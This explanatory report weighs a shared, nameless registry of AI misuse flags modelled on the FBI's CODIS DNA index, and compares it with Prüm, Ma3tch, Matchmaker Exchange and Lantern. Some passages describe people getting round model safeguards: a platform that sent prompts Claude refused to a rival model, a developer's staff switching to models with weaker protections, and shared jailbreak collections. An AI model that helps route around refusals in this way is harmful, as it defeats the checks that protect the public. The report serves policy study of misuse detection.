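# Sharing AI misuse flags without names: the CODIS model and its limits

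## Why would AI developers want to know whom their rivals have flagged?

Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, watch for people who use the models for fraud, hacking, covert propaganda or weapons work, and close the accounts of those they catch. Each company sees only its own customers, so someone banned by one can open an account with another the same day without the second company knowing what the first learned.

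A shared AI misuse registry would let developers find out that they had flagged the same actor without giving each other lists of users. The idea comes from CODIS, the FBI's system for comparing DNA profiles, which keeps names out of its national index and lets the laboratory that holds a name decide whether to release it. Nobody appears to have built or publicly proposed such a registry for AI. The case for building one depends on how often the same people misuse several developers' systems and how much the developers already tell each other.

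### The same actor at several developers

The plainest example in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a small operation in Kenya. One person was using Anthropic's model Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic's investigators found the operation while looking into suspected fake campaigning in Kenya, after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. The operation did little damage, and Anthropic put it on the lowest step of a six-step scale of reach. But it is a documented case of one developer's suspicion leading to a ban at another, through a tip passed on by hand. Anthropic does not explain what the tip contained, so OpenAI may have supplied an email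 address or only a description of behaviour.

Developers also learn about actors their rivals have flagged through published reports, though more slowly. In 2024 OpenAI broke up an influence operation that it named A2Z. The following year Anthropic exposed an operation it had found, and OpenAI's investigators connected it to the actor behind A2Z. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), they could do so because Anthropic had published a detailed account.

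Some actors use several developers' models at once. Anthropic found a China-based studio that had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them mostly with invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 of these characters in conversations with at least 25,000 real users. Another company's small model suggested replies for the paid human workers mixed in among the fakes, and an image-editing model made the profile pictures. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges behind it. A company that supplied only the pictures presumably had even less to go on. A registry that compared flags would have helped only if at least two of the companies were already suspicious. To help a developer that suspected nothing, the registry would have to let developers check ordinary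 customers against their rivals' flags, which would be far more intrusive.

The most serious of these cases began in May 2026, when one of Anthropic's automated filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform's developer had set it up so that prompts Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts it could find and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

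That case is evidence both for and against a registry. When one company refused, the work went straight to another, which is the gap a registry is meant to close. But an operator who returns with new identities will not match on an old email address. Anthropic also withheld the names of the research institutes, saying that it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm and that naming them could expose them to harm. A nameless system would be most useful for suspicions like these, which are serious enough to pass on but too uncertain to attach to a name in public.

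Other actors switch to models that no registry could cover. In October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report, from which OpenAI's investigators concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without their model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the case and the user's references to DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese models that the wider operation ran on its own machines. Someone who runs a model locally has no account for its developer to flag.

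It is unclear how common this is. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was increasingly catching actors who seemed to use more than one company's models. But the companies chose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. None of the reports gives the number of banned users who reappeared at a rival, which a developer would want to know before deciding whether to pay for a registry.

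### What developers already share

The main formal channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff at first briefed researchers at member firms on what other members were publishing, including OpenAI's threat reports. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share more. The six participating firms are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, none of which is Chinese.

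The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, sets out the terms. Members may share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent);
- threats, which may include "potential threat actors", methods of attack and technical traces of an attack;
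- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or offensive hacking.

Recipients may use what they learn for nine safety and security purposes, such as improving their threat detection, safeguards and misuse monitoring, testing their models, and preparing for incidents. One purpose expressly includes profiling threat actors, so members can evidently discuss particular groups.

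The agreement does not, however, describe a list of flagged users, and its definition of a threat is poorly suited to one. The definition covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, which clearly includes breaking into a model with stolen credentials. It probably does not cover a paying subscriber who uses a model to write fake Kenyan tweets, because the target is the Kenyan public, not the model. Much of what developers ban people for is this kind of misuse.

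The information members have shared so far has also been more about attacks than about the people behind them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Members have also used the arrangement to write guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work. The Forum planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership, and by May it was looking at what it might share with governments.

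The narrow scope is deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum believes that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses value once participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage. It therefore built legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and keep them within antitrust law. A registry would require more trust, because a list of flags reveals something about a company's customers, and perhaps about what its detection systems can and cannot detect, whereas a jailbreak reveals something about a model.

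Rivals have a strong commercial reason to share information in one area, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers accuse Chinese competitors of doing this covertly and on a huge scale. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

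Anthropic's later findings show why developers would want to know whom their rivals have flagged. The company attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used a shell company to run a resale service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic and OpenAI were serving the same hidden customer. Staff at a third developer, Zhipu, stopped using Anthropic's best public model because its safeguards were spoiling their results. They switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, whose protections they judged weaker.

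Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against such networks, so Anthropic's investigators try to identify the organisation behind each one. A registry of individual accounts would help them mainly by providing clues to that organisation's identity.

Developers also publish technical traces, such as web domains and server addresses, which anyone can compare with their own records. These traces can link activity in two places. OpenAI found that the email address behind one ChatGPT account had also been used to send phishing messages, according to other researchers' reports. The drawback of publishing traces is that the actor can read them too.

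*BinaryShield* (2025), the nearest thing to a registry in the research literature, shares information about attacks but not about users. It is a design for turning a suspicious prompt into a fingerprint, a short string of bits that keeps enough of the prompt's meaning for another service to recognise a similar attack. The original words are supposed to be impossible to reconstruct from it. The motivating example is a single company whose business and consumer services are not allowed to pass raw prompts to each other. If the design works as intended, a second service can block the same attack without learning who tried it. Technology companies do exchange signals about accounts in one field, child sexual exploitation, through a programme called Lantern. There seems to be no public proposal or pilot for a general list of flagged AI users, although two companies could run one privately.

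### How a registry would handle one case

The vocabulary is easiest to follow through an example. Suppose that a registry had existed when OpenAI caught its repeat offender in Kenya.

OpenAI would have recorded a flag, which is a judgement that somebody had used an account for a defined kind of misuse, in this case fake grassroots campaigning. That judgement can be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that some requests, such as translating a text or building a website, could be innocent or abusive depending on their context. A flag also attaches to an account, which more than one person may use. Anthropic found a reseller sharing a single account among more than a dozen unrelated customers.

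OpenAI would then upload a record to the index, the central store that the software searches. The index would hold a record number and a profile, but no name. A profile is the data that the software compares. In CODIS, it is a set of numbers that describe a person's DNA at certain points. In an AI registry, it might be a scrambled form of a phone number or email address, or a description of how the person used the model. The registry consists of the index, the developers that contribute to it and the rules they agree to.

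Some weeks later Anthropic flags an account of its own, and the software finds that the two profiles agree. This is a match, but staff at the two companies would still have to check it by comparing their evidence. If they confirmed the link and it advanced an investigation, the match would become a hit.

The main danger of sharing records without names is re-identification, which means working out whom a record describes, usually by combining it with other information. For example, a profile might record that a user writes tweets in batches of 50, praises Kenya's energy minister and uses the same template to promote retail brands. Someone who works in marketing in Nairobi might be able to guess who the user is within a minute.

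A registry would have to find the same actor at two developers, even when that actor tries to avoid detection. One propagandist in Bangladesh, for example, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Matching on email addresses would catch careless actors, and matching on behaviour might catch more, but more detailed descriptions would make people easier to re-identify. The registry would also have to hide everyone else from both rival developers and whoever runs the index. That includes people whom only one company has flagged, some of them by mistake.

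Finally, an AI version of CODIS would have to leave disclosure to whoever holds the name, but an AI developer may not know the name. Anthropic closed the Kenyan account without learning who was behind it, so even after a confirmed hit it could have given OpenAI little more than sign-up details and a record of what the person had asked Claude to write.

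## How does CODIS match DNA profiles without storing names?

A laboratory that uploads an offender's DNA profile to CODIS normally knows whose it is, because the authorities took the sample from someone they had convicted, arrested or detained.

The FBI started CODIS, the Combined DNA Index System, in 1990 as a pilot software project serving 14 state and local laboratories. Congress gave it a legal basis in the DNA Identification Act of 1994, and the national index opened in 1998. By 2020, more than 190 public laboratories participated, according to the FBI's *Combined DNA Index System (CODIS)*.

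CODIS has local, state and national levels. *Forensic Update* (2025) describes how this works in North Carolina. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg police laboratory and a western branch of the State Crime Lab run local databases, the State Crime Lab in Raleigh runs the state database, and the FBI runs the National DNA Index System (NDIS). Laboratories pass qualifying profiles up to the next level. A state may also keep data that the FBI does not accept, such as extra genetic markers, if state law allows.

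The FBI's *National DNA Index System (NDIS) Operational Procedures Manual* (version 8, 2019) contains the rules for the national level. Version 14 took effect in July 2025, so some of the details below may have changed.

### What a national record contains

A DNA profile in CODIS describes 20 places on the chromosomes, known as the core loci. At each locus, a short stretch of DNA repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone inherits two copies of each locus, one from each parent, so an analyst normally records two numbers. For example, 14 repeats on one copy and 17 on the other are recorded as "14,17". A complete profile has about 40 numbers, which a computer can easily compare with those in millions of other profiles.

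In 2017 the FBI increased the number of required loci from 13 to 20, partly to distinguish people more reliably. Many older records have only the original 13, so the software searches on those first and uses the newer loci to filter the results. One criterion for choosing the new loci was that they have no known association with a medical condition.

Besides the profile, a national record lists an identifier for the agency that submitted it, a specimen number, and the laboratory personnel responsible for the analysis. It does not contain the name, Social Security number or criminal record number of the person the DNA came from, and only missing-person records may include a date of birth. The national index does not hold the physical samples either.

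In the early 1990s, while developing the CODIS software, the FBI asked a group of privacy advocates for their views. They suggested that the database hold no names or other personally identifying information, and the FBI built it that way.

The records are pseudonymised, not anonymous, because the contributing laboratory can use the specimen number to look up the person. People are protected because different parties hold the index and the names. Whether anyone could work out a name from the profile itself is a separate question.

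For some federal records, however, the FBI both runs the index and contributes the profiles, and only its internal rules and federal law keep the two roles apart. Border and immigration officers send detainees' samples to the FBI Laboratory, which produces the profiles and adds them to the index. The FBI also keeps the samples, which contain far more genetic information than the profiles, according to Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database* (2026).

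### How a crime-scene profile gets in

Suppose that a burglar in Charlotte cuts his hand on a broken window and leaves blood on the glass. Before the police laboratory can send a profile from that blood to the national index, it needs documents to show three things:

- A crime took place. A case number or police report will usually do, but if the police decide that there was no crime, the profile is not eligible.
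- The sample came from the crime scene and appears to belong to the perpetrator.
- Investigators have asked for elimination samples where these are relevant. In a burglary, they would ask the homeowner for DNA so that the laboratory could rule the homeowner out.

The second rule keeps out most DNA that police take from a suspect or a suspect's belongings. If officers find a gun on someone they are arresting, a swab from it generally does not qualify, because they would expect to find the suspect's DNA on it. Without this rule, police could put a suspect into the national index by swabbing something in his pockets. However, states whose own laws allow them to collect suspects' DNA can ask the FBI for permission to upload those profiles to a separate part of the index.

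The third rule requires investigators only to request an elimination sample, not obtain one. If the homeowner refused, the laboratory could still upload the profile from the blood, which might be the homeowner's. If the homeowner gives a sample and it matches the blood, the laboratory must remove the profile from the national index. The laboratory may never upload the elimination sample itself, because federal law bars the index from including DNA that people volunteer solely to be ruled out.

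Crime-scene DNA is often damaged or mixed with someone else's. A laboratory may upload a partial or mixed profile only if the profile includes results for at least eight of the original 13 loci and is expected to match no more than about one in ten million unrelated people by chance.

Analysts estimate the chance of a random match by multiplying the shares of people who would match at each locus. If one person in eight would match at each of eight loci, the chance of matching at all eight is one in 8⁸, or about one in 17 million, and the profile passes. If one in seven would match at each locus, the chance is about one in 6 million, and the profile fails. The FBI applies the test at what it calls moderate stringency, which allows for differences in how many numbers each profile has at a locus.

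Even a one-in-ten-million profile can match someone by chance in an index this large. The index held 19.1 million offender profiles in July 2021, according to *CODIS and NDIS Update* by Grossweiler (2021), then the FBI official in charge of it. That total includes people who had only been arrested or detained. A crime-scene profile that only just passed the test would match about two of those people by chance, assuming none were related to its source. A complete profile from a single person is far rarer, so chance matches are mainly a problem with poor samples. They are one reason a CODIS match cannot simply produce a name.

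For a serious violent crime, the FBI may run a one-time search with only seven of the original loci if the profile still passes the one-in-ten-million test. The laboratory must request the search through its state's CODIS administrator.

### From a match to a name

Suppose the Charlotte burglar was convicted earlier in Virginia, and Virginia's laboratory uploaded his profile at the time. The software compares the two profiles, finds that they match, and automatically sends a report to both laboratories.

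Both laboratories learn of the match: Charlotte, which has the unsolved case, and Virginia, which has the name. The result omits only the name, so the analysts have to talk to each other to take the case further.

The FBI calls a match at this stage a candidate match, and *CODIS DNA Casework* (2024), a North Carolina laboratory procedure, requires a qualified scientist to verify it. The laboratories go through the following steps:

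1. Analysts at both laboratories look at the two profiles and decide whether they could have come from the same person. If the profiles agree exactly at every locus, any current or former DNA analyst with the right qualifications may do this. If the agreement is looser at any locus, Charlotte must use a casework analyst qualified in the technology.
2. Charlotte's laboratory pulls the case file and checks that the profile really belongs to that burglary. It may also ask the police whether they have solved the case.
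3. Charlotte tells Virginia that the match needs confirming. Virginia's laboratory looks for administrative errors in its handling of the offender's sample. It also checks who the offender is by comparing biographical details and, ideally, biometric data such as fingerprints, and it verifies that his offence was one for which the law allowed it to keep his DNA.
4. If everything is in order, Virginia confirms the match and gives Charlotte the name. Charlotte's laboratory passes it on to the police, and Virginia may also alert other criminal justice agencies in the interests of public safety.

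If the analysts rule the offender out at the first step, the process stops and Virginia normally does not share the name. The exception is for some partial matches, where the two profiles are similar enough to suggest that a close relative of the offender left the DNA. The FBI does not deliberately search the national index for relatives, though ten states were doing so in their own databases by 2020.

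If the profiles match but Virginia's laboratory cannot verify the offender's identity or offence, it follows its own procedures to decide whether to release the name. An old clerical error could therefore delay a correct identification, but the same check could stop the police from pursuing the wrong person if somebody mislabelled a tube.

Even a confirmed match is only a lead, so Charlotte's laboratory must tell the police that it needs a new sample from the suspect. The police have to obtain the sample legally and keep a record of everyone who handles it. The laboratory can then compare it with the blood on the window.

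Laboratories sometimes share names earlier, and in the opposite direction. If the Charlotte police had already solved the burglary, their laboratory would give Virginia the culprit's name and ask whether it matched the name Virginia had. If the names differed, staff would look for known aliases, then compare fingerprints and other identifying information, and finally search for a processing error in Virginia. If they found none, they would refer the discrepancy to the police.

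The FBI does not set a strict deadline for this process. It requires each state to have a written procedure for matches between laboratories in that state, including a "best effort" to resolve them within 30 business days, or about six weeks.

### Matches between two crime scenes

The software sometimes links DNA profiles from two crime scenes, even when neither has a known offender. It sends a report to each laboratory responsible for one of the profiles, and analysts there check the match. Once they confirm it, they exchange enough information for the investigators to contact each other. The police may then realise that they are looking for the same person, even though they don't know who it is.

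If one of the cases has been solved, its laboratory has a name that the other laboratory wants. The FBI lets each jurisdiction decide, under its own laws and rules, whether to disclose that name. The laboratory has less freedom with an offender match, where it normally hands over the name as soon as the checks succeed.

An AI registry would mostly produce matches of this second kind, because it would compare suspicious accounts with each other and, as in the Kenyan case, the developers might not know who was behind them. CODIS offers a precedent for linking two such cases and letting the investigators talk. To identify someone, however, CODIS depends on a file of known offenders, and AI developers have nothing comparable.

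### Removal, access and penalties

The laboratory that enters a record remains responsible for it. The laboratory must delete the record from the national index if its own files no longer support the record or the law no longer allows it to keep the record. Participating states must also remove an offender's profile when a court overturns the conviction that justified it. They must remove the profile of someone who was only arrested if the person is acquitted, the charges are dismissed, or prosecutors do not file charges in time.

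The state's CODIS administrator deletes the record and runs an upload, which removes it from the state and national databases. If the record has already matched one from another state, the administrator must warn the laboratories involved, and the FBI then deletes the match. If the match remained, a person removed from the index could still appear as a lead in another state.

To have their profiles removed, people whose DNA the federal government took, or their lawyers, must write to the FBI and enclose a certified copy of a final court order for every conviction or charge that could have justified keeping the profile. Even someone who was never charged needs a court order establishing that fact. The FBI does not process requests without a court order. If a request succeeds, the FBI removes the profile and destroys the sample.

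Anyone may ask to see their own record or challenge its accuracy. If a state laboratory contributed the record, the FBI refers the request to that laboratory, because the FBI cannot look up a person in an index that has no names. Defendants may see the DNA evidence in their own cases, but the law does not let them search the whole index or see unconfirmed matches.

Under federal law, disclosing identifiable DNA information from the national index without authorisation can bring a fine of up to $100,000. Obtaining DNA samples or information without authorisation can bring a fine of up to $250,000, a year in prison, or both. A laboratory that breaks the privacy rules can also lose access to the index. States that join can keep laws that are stricter than the federal rules, but not looser ones.

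Outside auditors examine each laboratory at least once every two years, and the Justice Department's inspector general carries out separate audits. Everyone who can log in to CODIS needs an FBI security check.

### How much CODIS finds

According to *Forensic Update*, the national database was routinely searching more than 21 million profiles in April 2025. GovCIO Media's *This FBI Database Made DNA Science a ‘Factory’ vs ‘Boutique’* gives totals of more than 25 million profiles and more than 700,000 investigations aided since the system began. The higher profile count may include profiles that laboratories have since removed. Much of the recent growth has come from immigration enforcement, which helped raise the number of detainees in the index from about 145,000 in July 2021 to more than 3.34 million by December 2025.

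Grossweiler broke down the hits up to July 2021 by type:

| Type of hit | Number |
|---|---|
| Crime scene to offender, same state | 419,544 |
| Crime scene to offender, different states | 64,743 |
| Crime scene to crime scene | 90,486 |

Only about 13% of the hits on offenders crossed a state line, so most of the benefit came from matches within a state, where the laboratories work under the same law. The national index added a smaller number of cases that investigators could not have solved with state databases alone. These figures include only confirmed matches that gave investigators new information, so they do not show how many matches analysts rejected.

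The figures also depend on what a state counts. The California Department of Justice's *Proposition 69 DNA Databank Program* lists 123,855 hits and 157,569 investigations aided by the end of 2025, so one hit can apparently help more than one investigation.

Much of the everyday use of CODIS involves property crime, although the FBI describes it as a tool for linking violent crimes. The Indiana State Police's *Combined DNA Index System (CODIS) Statistics* (2026) lists 10,512 Indiana cases in which a hit pointed to a potential suspect. More than half were burglaries or thefts, 2,169 were sexual assaults and 356 were homicides or other death investigations.

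### Faster matching with Rapid DNA

Until recently, CODIS was slow partly because laboratories were. Rapid DNA machines can turn a mouth swab into a profile in one or two hours without a laboratory. In 2019 the FBI did not allow police to use them on crime-scene samples for CODIS. Rules that took effect in July 2025 lifted the ban, and the FBI's *Guide to All Things Rapid DNA* (2026) lists six conditions:

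- the machine must operate under the accreditation of a CODIS laboratory;
- staff must process the sample under the FBI's 2025 quality standards;
- the FBI must have approved the cartridge that holds the sample;
- the laboratory must have validated the method for that cartridge;
- qualified laboratory staff must interpret and review the results before any search;
- the sample must meet the usual requirements for crime-scene evidence.

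As of 1 May 2026 the FBI had not approved any cartridge for this purpose, but it has since approved one made by Thermo Fisher, according to HSToday's *FBI Approves Thermo Fisher Scientific’s Rapid DNA Crime Scene Profiles*. In July the sheriff's office in Marion County, Florida, reported the country's first hit from crime-scene evidence processed this way. The hit came one day after processing, according to WFTV's *Marion County reports first nationwide rapid DNA forensic match* (2026). Before the programme, DNA results took an average of 170 days in violent cases and 466 days in non-violent ones, according to Forensic Magazine's *Florida Sheriff’s Office First to Receive Result via Rapid DNA System*.

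One fast result does not show how long the machines will take on average, and they suit some kinds of evidence better than others. Nott's *FBI Approves Rapid DNA Workflow for CODIS* lists mixtures, contaminated samples and the tiny traces people leave by touching things among the samples less likely to qualify. Civil liberties advocates also worry that quick results will tempt police to make arrests before anyone has weighed all the evidence. The new machines shorten the wait for a profile, but the FBI has kept human review, the main check on profiles, for crime-scene samples.

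Processing has also become faster for samples from known people. In September, Kimery (2026) reported in *FBI clears 1.8 million sample DNA backlog* that the FBI had cleared a backlog that built up as immigration authorities sent in more samples.

Rapid DNA changes the basic design more at police booking stations, where officers can now swab people they arrest. The machine produces a full profile from about 85–90% of mouth swabs without an analyst and immediately adds it to CODIS. The software then compares the profile with a special list of profiles from unsolved crimes that pose a risk to public safety. If it finds a match, it instantly alerts the officers holding the person, the arresting agency and the investigators on the old case.

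The profile in the index still has no name attached, but the officers who receive the alert have the arrestee with them. They confirmed the person's identity, by fingerprints or another biometric check, before the profile entered CODIS. The FBI therefore drops the separate confirmation of the arrestee, and lists this among the system's benefits.

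## Where else has matching without names been tried?

CODIS operates in one country, under one federal law, and its members are public laboratories. A registry of AI misuse would have to work between rival companies and across borders. Four other systems each meet some of those conditions. European police forces use Prüm to search each other's DNA and fingerprint databases. Financial investigators use Ma3tch to find out whether they are looking into the same people. Doctors use Matchmaker Exchange to look for a second patient with the same rare genetic finding. Technology companies use Lantern to warn each other about child sexual exploitation, and they share usernames and email addresses openly.

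### Prüm: police searches across borders

Each EU country keeps its own DNA database. Under decisions the EU adopted in 2008, police in one country can search another country's database and learn whether it contains a matching profile before anyone discloses personal details. EU officials call this a "hit/no-hit" search, but CODIS staff would call such a hit a "match" because nobody has checked it yet.

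Under the 2008 system, each country needed a separate connection to every other country, or at least 26 connections for each type of data. The European Parliament and Council's *Prüm II Regulation* (2024) replaces these with a central router that sends a search to all the national databases at once and returns any matches. The profiles stay in the national databases, so there is no central index. The regulation came into force on 25 April 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/982* (2024).

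Suppose French police find blood at the scene of a burglary, and the burglar's DNA profile is in the German database. Under the new rules, France sends the profile from the blood through the router with a reference number, a country code and a code marking the DNA as unidentified. The German database runs the search automatically, and France receives the matching profile with its German reference number. If France wants to pursue the match, it must tell Germany and have a qualified member of staff compare the profiles.

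France must also describe the facts of the case and name the offence, so that German officials can judge whether the request is proportionate. Germany then has 48 hours to send the person's basic details, and a human must approve the release. The details include the person's name, date of birth, nationality and the offence for which Germany took the DNA.

Two days is much shorter than the 30 business days the FBI suggests for matches within a state. But the 48 hours begin only after France has confirmed the match and explained its case, and the article on DNA searches sets no deadline for France to decide whether to confirm. A country whose law requires a judge's permission may also take longer.

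If the German profile came from another unsolved crime, Germany has no name to send, so it sends the date and place where police collected the DNA, the offence, the case number and the authority in charge. AI developers could share a similar set of details about accounts whose owners they cannot identify. If the set were fixed, both companies would know what to expect from a match, and neither could ask for a user's whole history.

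False matches are a particular concern when a country first joins the router, because it must compare its entire DNA database with everyone else's. Suppose it has 1,000 partial profiles from crime scenes, each likely to match one person in ten million by chance. If the other countries hold profiles of ten million people, it should expect about 1,000 false matches. The European Parliament and Council therefore told the European Commission to set minimum quality standards for DNA profiles. The Commission must also evaluate the system three years after the router and a related police-records system begin operating, so the first official evaluation cannot come before 2027.

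Prüm II also covers photographs of faces, for offences with a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison. The reply to a search includes the matching photographs before anyone has confirmed that they show the same person. A photograph has no name on it, but an officer could recognise the face or show it to a witness.

#### Matching on names

EPRIS, the police-records system, is the part of Prüm II most like an AI registry. Countries that choose to take part create an index of people they suspect or have convicted of crimes. The index covers names, aliases, dates of birth, nationality, country of birth and gender. Software replaces the names and aliases with strings of characters, and the system must prevent other countries and Europol, the EU's police agency, from turning the strings back into names. The regulation does not expressly require the same treatment for dates of birth or the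 other details.

An officer searches with at least two of a first name, a family name and a date of birth. The reply gives the number of matches, their reference numbers, how good each match is and which countries hold the records. To get more information, the officer sends a reasoned request through Europol's messaging system, and the country with the record decides whether to share it. That country must deal with the request "without delay", but the 48-hour deadline does not apply.

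EPRIS has two other rules that a registry could copy. A country may search the others' indexes only if it opens its own to them. Each country must also record why its officers made each search, including the case it relates to, so that auditors can look for improper searches.

These rules may change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft law on Europol, would amend Prüm II.

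### Ma3tch: sharing a list that the recipient cannot read

Banks in the EU must report suspicious payments to a national financial intelligence unit, which decides whether to pass a case to the police or prosecutors. In 2002 several of these units began using FIU.net, a network for exchanging information about people and transactions. A new version went live on 3 February 2025, according to Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025). The network then served the units of all 27 EU countries, Norway's unit and Europol, and Iceland and Liechtenstein were due to join.

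One of its functions, Ma3tch, lets a unit check whether another country already knows about someone. FCInet, a separate network of tax and financial crime agencies that uses the same tool, explains the steps. An agency chooses which records to include, the software turns them into a pseudonymised filter, and the agency decides which partners will receive it. Each partner then compares the filter with its own records and sees only what the two have in common. Staff check these matches before following them up.

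For example, investigators in Lisbon who received a filter from Dublin might find that Dublin also had a file on the director of a company they were investigating. They would not see who else was on Dublin's list, and Dublin would not have to hand its list to a central body.

The agency that receives the filter does the comparison, so it is likely to be the first to know about a match. In principle, it could also test names it had no good reason to ask about. AI developers might worry about this if they sent filters to rivals, who could use them to find out whether a valuable business customer had been flagged elsewhere. Private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods for comparing lists, can make such searches harder.

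#### Why Europol had to stop running FIU.net

Europol ran FIU.net from 2016. In December 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies use personal data, banned it from running the network. The law governing Europol limited the kinds of people whose data it could process. To comply, Europol would have had to treat everyone involved in a suspicious transaction as a suspect. But financial intelligence units work before a criminal investigation begins, and each country defines a suspect differently. A board that advised on Europol's data protection concluded that nobody could consistently ensure that Europol had the legal power to handle everything on the network.

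The EDPS considered FIU.net too important to shut down, so it suspended the ban for a year to give another body time to take over. The European Commission has hosted the network since 2021 and must hand it to the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority by 10 July 2027. The handover had not yet happened in June 2026, according to Transparency International EU's *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026).

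The ruling matters for an AI registry because a developer's flag is also a suspicion formed before any police investigation. Europol was only the technical administrator of a decentralised network, but it still needed legal authority to process the data. A company or nonprofit running a registry could not assume it was exempt because it only operated the software. However, the ban covered all of FIU.net, which also carries case files about identifiable people, so it does not settle whether Europol could lawfully have run a service that only compared filters.

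FIU.net also shows that members can use a shared system unevenly. The European Commission's *Assessing the framework for cooperation between Financial Intelligence Units* (2019) concluded that some countries were not meeting their obligation to pass on information relevant to other member states, and that several more were only partly meeting it. The finding concerned reports that units must send each other, not Ma3tch. But if public authorities fail to share information when the law requires it, AI companies with no such duty may well fail to share it too.

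### Matchmaker Exchange: a match that needs no name

Doctors can often use a match without learning who the other patient is. Matchmaker Exchange links databases of patients whose illnesses seem to have a genetic cause that nobody has yet identified. Finding a damaged gene in one patient proves little, because everyone carries some unusual genetic variants. If an unrelated patient has similar symptoms and damage to the same gene, the gene is a much more plausible cause.

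A clinician enters the suspected gene and describes the patient's symptoms in standard terms, but doesn't enter the patient's name. The clinician's database sends the query to others in the network, and a match puts the clinician in touch with the person responsible for the other case. The two can then compare the cases in detail and, if the evidence is strong enough, publish a paper on a newly recognised condition. The patients' names usually stay with their own doctors.

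Developers could use some matches in the same way. If two companies found that they had both banned users running the same kind of investment scam, their investigators could compare methods and improve their filters without exchanging names. This would not help them find a particular person, and they would have less reason to cooperate than doctors do. Unlike patients, who usually benefit from a match, scammers will change their methods to avoid one. The description may also identify someone even without a name, and researchers have studied how people can misuse genomic query services to detect whether a particular person is in a database.

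### Lantern: sharing the accounts themselves

The Tech Coalition, an industry body that works against child sexual exploitation online, launched Lantern in 2023 after a two-year pilot. Meta, a member, hosts it. A company that finds abuse on its service can upload "signals", which include web links, keywords, digital fingerprints of known images, and account details such as usernames and email addresses. Other members check the signals and investigate any that seem relevant to their own services.

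Lantern has no nameless index. If a company uploads someone's email address by mistake, other companies may see it even if that person has never used their services. With CODIS or Prüm, the laboratory or country that holds the name can still catch an error after a match, before it releases the name, but a company using Lantern has to catch the error before it uploads anything.

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* describes several safeguards. Companies must validate signals before uploading them, label the type of abuse and say how far they have reviewed the case. A recipient must do its own review and may act only under its own policies. Lantern never closes an account automatically. Members must also withdraw signals that no longer apply and let users appeal. Since 2024, members have been able to send a signal to selected companies instead of all of them.

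Sharing account details openly can produce results quickly once a company acts. In one case, Twitch uploaded signals that led Meta to a man who appeared to be abusing boys online. He seemed to be the head coach of a children's football academy in Britain, and had posed as a teenage girl on Instagram. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, British police later arrested him.

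#### Banks may receive but not send

In August 2024 the Tech Coalition began a pilot that allowed selected American financial companies to use Lantern. Block, Western Union and later PayPal joined. These companies could see only a separate database, where technology companies uploaded signals after confirming that a case involved money. The financial companies could not upload any themselves. The pilot has since become permanent, and financial institutions can still only receive signals, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*.

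The rule keeps Lantern from becoming a channel through which banks tell social media companies about their customers. Signals from Meta about one exploitation network still helped Block find 18 connected accounts on its payment service, Cash App, which it closed and reported to the authorities. But during the pilot, the banks had trouble getting enough context to investigate properly. An AI registry with receive-only members would probably have the same problem, because a bank told only that an AI developer had banned an email address would have little reason to act.

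#### What the numbers measure

The Tech Coalition publishes yearly figures on what members upload and what they do about it:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals uploaded | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Signals containing account details | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Companies reporting results | 10 | 26 |
| Accounts acted on | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web links acted on | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted on | 7,048 | 17,778 |

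These actions are in addition to anything the company that uploaded the signal had already done. The Tech Coalition advertises a total of more than 350,000 actions, but that covers 2023 to 2025. The figures for 2025 add up to 76,928.

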